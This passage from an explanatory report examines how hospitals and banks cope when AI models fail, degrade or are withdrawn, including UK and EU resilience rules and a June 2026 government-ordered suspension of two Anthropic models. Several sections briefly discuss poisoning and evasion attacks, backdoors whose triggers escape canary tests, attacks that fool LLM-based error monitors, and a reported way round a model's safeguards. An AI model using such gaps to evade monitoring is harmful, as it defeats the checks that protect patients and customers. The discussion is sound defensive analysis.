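### Finding the time

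Even alert and skilled clinicians can't replace a model that does several people's work. Suppose a model reads 400 scans a day, and the one radiologist on duty can read 60 without it. If the hospital withdraws the model, 340 scans go unread on the first day, and the backlog reaches 1,700 after five days. Keeping up would take seven radiologists (400 / 60 = 6.7).

The hospital can protect the sickest patients by ranking the scans by urgency. If 40 of each day's 400 are urgent, the radiologist can read all of those and 20 others, and the hospital can defer the rest or send them elsewhere. But somebody has to rank them without the model. Sorting 400 referral letters at one minute each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the hospital also needs a nurse or clerk who knows what to look for.

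If the hospital suspects tampering, past scans may also need rechecking. If the fault might have begun five working days earlier, the model has already processed 2,000 scans, which would take one radiologist more than 33 days to recheck. The radiologist could start with patients whose doctors suspected cancer but whose scans the model marked as clear.

Time also limits how well anyone can supervise the model before it fails. A clinician who reads 60 scans in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, but one who checks all 400 of the model's answers in that time has only 72 seconds for each. A hospital that calls this human oversight is relying on checks much shorter than a normal reading.

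The gap is smaller when AI supports radiologists instead of replacing them. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, summarised by Sánchez, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.2% compared with the usual double reading, in which two people read every mammogram. It also raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If a clinic cut its reading staff to match, losing the AI would increase the remaining staff's workload by 79% (1 / 0.558 = 1.79). They could just manage if only one person read each mammogram until the AI was working again, since this takes about half the work of double reading, but patients would lose the second reader.

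### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. An experiment with 199 participants, cited by Liu and colleagues, gives this some support. Interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. But answering first doesn't remove automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

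Reading first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a view, but made little difference if they saw them afterwards. Reading first also takes longer, because the clinician does the full task on every case. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring it only for a random sample of cases, which would also show how well its staff perform unaided.

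Another remedy is to warn doctors about doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly dividing 72 doctors who had trained in using AI into two groups. Both could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. The warnings raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

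The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would also make. An attack that fools several models could turn the light green. According to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, but that has a similar weakness. In the skin-lesion tests, one model's confidence rose when it received a false diagnosis.

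Less evidence supports regular practice without the model. Liu and colleagues recommend occasional unaided tasks to reveal whether AI is helping less experienced workers learn or masking a loss of skill. Practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, so if their detection rate fell because of the AI, frequent practice did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback, such as a monthly report of their own unaided detection rates.

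Liu and colleagues also want organisations to rehearse periods when an AI tool is unavailable or gives poor results, much as Hollnagel's ability to respond requires. The proposal is reasonable, but it does not come from clinical trials. In the radiology department above, a rehearsal would replace the assumed 60 scans a day with a measured number and show whether the referral letters contain enough information to rank the rest.

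## Finance: operational resilience rules applied to AI models

UK banks and insurers have a legal duty to prepare for severe disruption, whereas a hospital can choose whether to rehearse losing a model. Since March 2025 they have had to show that they can keep disruption to their most important services within limits set in advance. Regulators call this operational resilience. The duty covers everything a service depends on, so it applies to AI models even though the rules don't single them out.

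### How the UK rules work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. Its *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services* tells firms to assume disruptions will happen and to focus on response and recovery.

A bank first draws up a short list of important business services. Each one provides something specific to people outside the bank, and its disruption could threaten the bank or, for larger firms, the UK's financial stability. Payroll would not qualify, but the bank must include any internal work that a listed service needs. For example, if traders can't act until the risk department clears a trade, the clearance process must be resilient too.

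For each service, the bank then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could accept. The tolerance must include a time limit and can include other measures, such as the share of normal capacity. It has to hold at peak times, and the bank must set it without considering what might cause the disruption or how likely it is. This helps with opaque models because the bank doesn't have to predict why one will fail.

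Next, the bank maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, including those that suppliers provide. It remains responsible if a supplier's failure pushes it over the limit. The bank then tests whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios, and should include some in which it expects to exceed it. The board must approve the list, the tolerances and a written self-assessment.

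Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide 10,000 loan applications a day, and its tolerance allows capacity to stay below 40% of normal for no more than two days. Its 50 loan officers can each decide 40 applications a day by hand. Without the model, they could decide 2,000 a day, or 20% of normal, so the bank would breach its tolerance on the third day. To prevent this, it could train 50 more people or keep a simple points table that can decide at least 2,000 clear-cut cases a day.

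The bank might also reasonably leave personal loans off its list, because a few days' delay would annoy customers without endangering the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, requires separate tolerances that reflect its own aims. In one of the PRA's examples, a disruption at a firm that holds securities for investors could harm customers after six hours and threatens the firm after eight.

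### DORA and the rules for critical suppliers

The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) compares it with the UK rules. DORA centres on information and communication technology. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and control their suppliers, and it provides for direct oversight of critical technology suppliers. An AI model that supports a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so all these duties apply to it. The UK rules start from the service, so a model matters to the extent that an important service depends on it.

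The UK has a separate regime for suppliers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published joint rules for such companies in November 2024. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies. Until the Treasury designates a supplier, regulators can influence that company mainly through the banks that buy from it.

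### Article 15 and its new dates

Other rules deal with whether an AI system is trustworthy. The most important for security is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including the poisoning and evasion attacks in the earlier cases. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text.

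Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way to achieve robustness, and it regulates the AI system rather than the bank's service. A credit model could meet every requirement and still leave the bank unable to lend if its supplier withdrew it. A bank could also have an excellent manual fallback but use an inaccurate model. Shelby mainly argues that managing trustworthiness does not make a bank resilient, and that banks often give the two jobs to different departments that don't share records.

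The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and exam marking. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), though Shelby describes it as a provisional agreement. A credit model already in use before 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives lenders a reason to launch new models early.

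Article 15 does not cover some of the models that criminals most want to fool. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that an AI system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk under the Act, and that systems for detecting money laundering usually aren't either. DORA and the UK rules have no such exception, so the resilience rules matter more for these models.

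### When a service is running but wrong

Shelby argues that rules designed around outages do not fit AI, because a model can degrade silently. When a payment system fails, it stops and everyone notices. But if a bank starts lending to a new group of customers, its credit model may misjudge many of them while passing every availability check. Engineers call this a grey failure, and Shelby thinks it is the normal kind of failure with AI. These failures are harder to investigate because some models give different answers to the same input, and because an automated system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone intervenes.

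This argument slightly overstates the gap in the rules. The PRA says that a service running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and it expects firms to test for this as well as for outages. It also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a bank can't be sure its data is correct. Article 15 requires consistent performance, which covers gradual decline too.

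However, the PRA does not say how many wrong loan decisions amount to insufficient integrity, and the only measure it makes compulsory is time. Shelby proposes that banks set tolerances for wrong answers as well as for outages. A bank would decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the service counts as failed, and switch to its fallback at that point. This requires a way to measure the model's loss of accuracy.

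### A drift check on a credit model

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants have changed. They sort applicants into bands and compare each band's actual share a with the share e that they expected from earlier data:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose half the applicants in the training data had incomes below £35,000 and half had more, but this month the split is 70% to 30%. Then

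PSI = (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) + (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50)

= 0.067 + 0.102

or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 signals a large shift, so somebody should look into this one. The model may still be accurate for the new mix of applicants, but the bank has less reason to assume so.

The index is almost useless against a careful attacker. If a fraudster moves one application in 10,000 from the lower band to the higher one, a 50/50 split becomes 49.99/50.01 and the PSI is 0.00000004. In a batch of 10,000 applications, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times as large. At a bank with a million applications a year, the same rate of fraud would affect 100 applications, worth £2 million if each led to a £20,000 loan. An attacker who raises an income without moving it into another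 band doesn't change the index.

The PSI also misses changes in how applicants behave. In a recession, the same mix of people may default twice as often while the index stays at zero. The bank has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones to detect this. If it expected 200 of 5,000 loans (4%) to default and 300 did, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, since random variation is usually around 14 defaults. But the bank might have to wait a year for this evidence. It also never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so an attack that wrongly lowers people's scores could stay hidden for longer.

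Shelby also recommends canary sets, fixed test cases that the bank runs through the model repeatedly. If a model normally gives the same score to the same application, a change in the scores of 500 old applications shows that somebody has altered the model or its settings. Canary sets can reveal an unannounced update by a supplier, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test cases. To catch individual frauds, the bank still has to verify what applicants tell it.

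Even a readable points table can become inaccurate when a bank's customers change. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than complexity. Shelby concedes that declining accuracy is much harder to monitor when a bank uses a model through a supplier's interface, because the supplier may change the version without notice.

### Sorting models by what could replace them

Shelby proposes that banks list the AI behind each important service and rate it in two ways. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer without the model. Substitutability is how easily the bank could carry on, either with another model or with a simpler process such as manual work or fixed rules. The combinations give four tiers:

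| Tier | Criticality | Possible replacement | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a replacement |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler process | Set a tolerance for running without the model and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | None | Watch for important services starting to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

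A customer-service chatbot belongs in tier 2 if the bank has enough call-centre staff to take over from it. If managers cut those staff because the chatbot works well, it moves to tier 1 even though the software has not changed. A payment-monitoring model also belongs in tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the fixed rules it replaced. The bank could move the model to tier 2 by restoring those rules and keeping them up to date.

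Shelby wants every model above tier 4 to have a stated fallback, and argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". People can take over from a model only if there are enough of them and they have kept in practice, as with clinicians in hospitals.

The framework is a sensible way to find models that a bank can't do without, but Shelby illustrates it only with invented examples, and two managers could place the same model in different tiers. It also ranks models by the harm from losing them, not by the harm an attacker could do with them. A chatbot that nobody would miss might have access to customers' records. Shelby recommends limiting what such systems can access, but the bank could not see the danger from the tier alone.

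### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials believed somebody had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but it disagreed that the method justified a recall.

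On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected government organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 became available again from 1 July. A bank whose loan service depended on Fable 5 would have been without the model for nearly three weeks, compared with the two-day tolerance above.

The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that Fable 5 had launched only three days before the order, so few firms can have become that dependent. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. A bank's own test should be harsher and assume that the bank loses all of a supplier's models at once.

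The evidence on how firms coped is mostly comments from executives. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, described teams losing access overnight "with no warning and no recourse" in NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously and that Europe had no ready alternative. Neither article measures how long any firm took to switch or describes a bank that breached a tolerance. Both executives work for companies that sell technology services, which may bias their views.

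*Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the restored model had extra safeguards and passed requests that triggered its security controls to an older model, Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that its performance had worsened. Complaints are weak evidence, but a bank with a canary set could have tested the claim on its own work. In any case, a bank should treat a restored model as a new one and repeat its tests, because a supplier can restore service with a model that performs worse without saying so.

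### Many banks, few suppliers

Before the withdrawal, the UK authorities had identified the danger of relying on a few suppliers. Shelby cites a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which about three-quarters of financial firms already used AI. Roughly a sixth of the uses involved large general-purpose models, which few companies supply. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that concentration among suppliers of models and computing infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions, according to Shelby.

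A bank can't assess this danger alone. Suppose ten banks each buy 100 units of computing from supplier A and name supplier B as their fallback. B has 300 units to spare. Each bank's test succeeds because B can take on one more customer. But if A fails, all ten turn to B, which can supply only 300 of the 1,000 units they need. Only a regulator that sees all ten plans could notice the problem. A fault or attack that affects A's model without stopping it could also cause the same wrong decisions at all ten banks.

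In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on a different danger, attackers who use AI. They warned that the most advanced models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to fix more software flaws more quickly, control risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover fast. The statement adds no new requirements and barely covers banks' dependence on AI models. The three bodies also suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences, since human staff may be too slow to stop automated attacks. A bank that follows this advice should add those defences to its list of dependencies, because if they rely on the same supplier as its services, one failure could disable both.

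### Cost, paperwork and shared faults

Fallbacks cost money every year, although the bank may never need them. If the 50 extra loan officers cost £50,000 each, the bank spends £2.5 million a year. If a long outage would cost it £10 million, the extra staff save money only when such outages happen more than once every four years. Birchall cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of UK organisations said cost and performance outweighed concerns about depending on foreign technology.

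The PRA discourages firms from spending much time on how likely different incidents are. This stops banks from dismissing a threat as improbable, but makes it harder to judge how much to spend. However, the PRA limits the burden by asking firms to prepare in proportion to the possible harm, and it doesn't expect them to survive every disaster. Some fallbacks are also cheap, such as a points table, which is easy to check and costs far less to maintain than employing 50 people.

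The rules can also lead banks to write good plans without building fallbacks that work. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* questions whether banks' plans for manual reviews and alternative processes, which look robust on paper, would work in practice. It notes that HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month for signs of financial crime. Even at 100 million a month and five seconds each, checking them by hand would take more than 900 people working full-time, so a plan that relied on manual review would be unrealistic. The PRA accepts paper-based assessments as one kind of test, partly because a live test could disrupt services to customers. To reduce that risk, a bank could switch off the model for only 1% of applications and measure how long its staff take to decide them.

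A backup model from another supplier may have the same faults as the original, since models tend to share errors. A backup that makes exactly the same mistakes can still replace a model removed by government order, but it will not help if the original has become inaccurate or an attacker has learned to fool it.

Even a good backup model needs preparation. Two models can rank applicants equally well but use different scales, so a score of 0.80 might mean a 3% risk of default from one and 6% from the other. A bank that switched suppliers overnight and kept the same cut-off could approve many loans it would normally refuse. It would also have to be able to explain the new model's refusals from the first day. The bank can avoid both problems by running the backup alongside the main model on a sample of real applications. This adds to the cost but lets the bank test a cut-off before it needs one.
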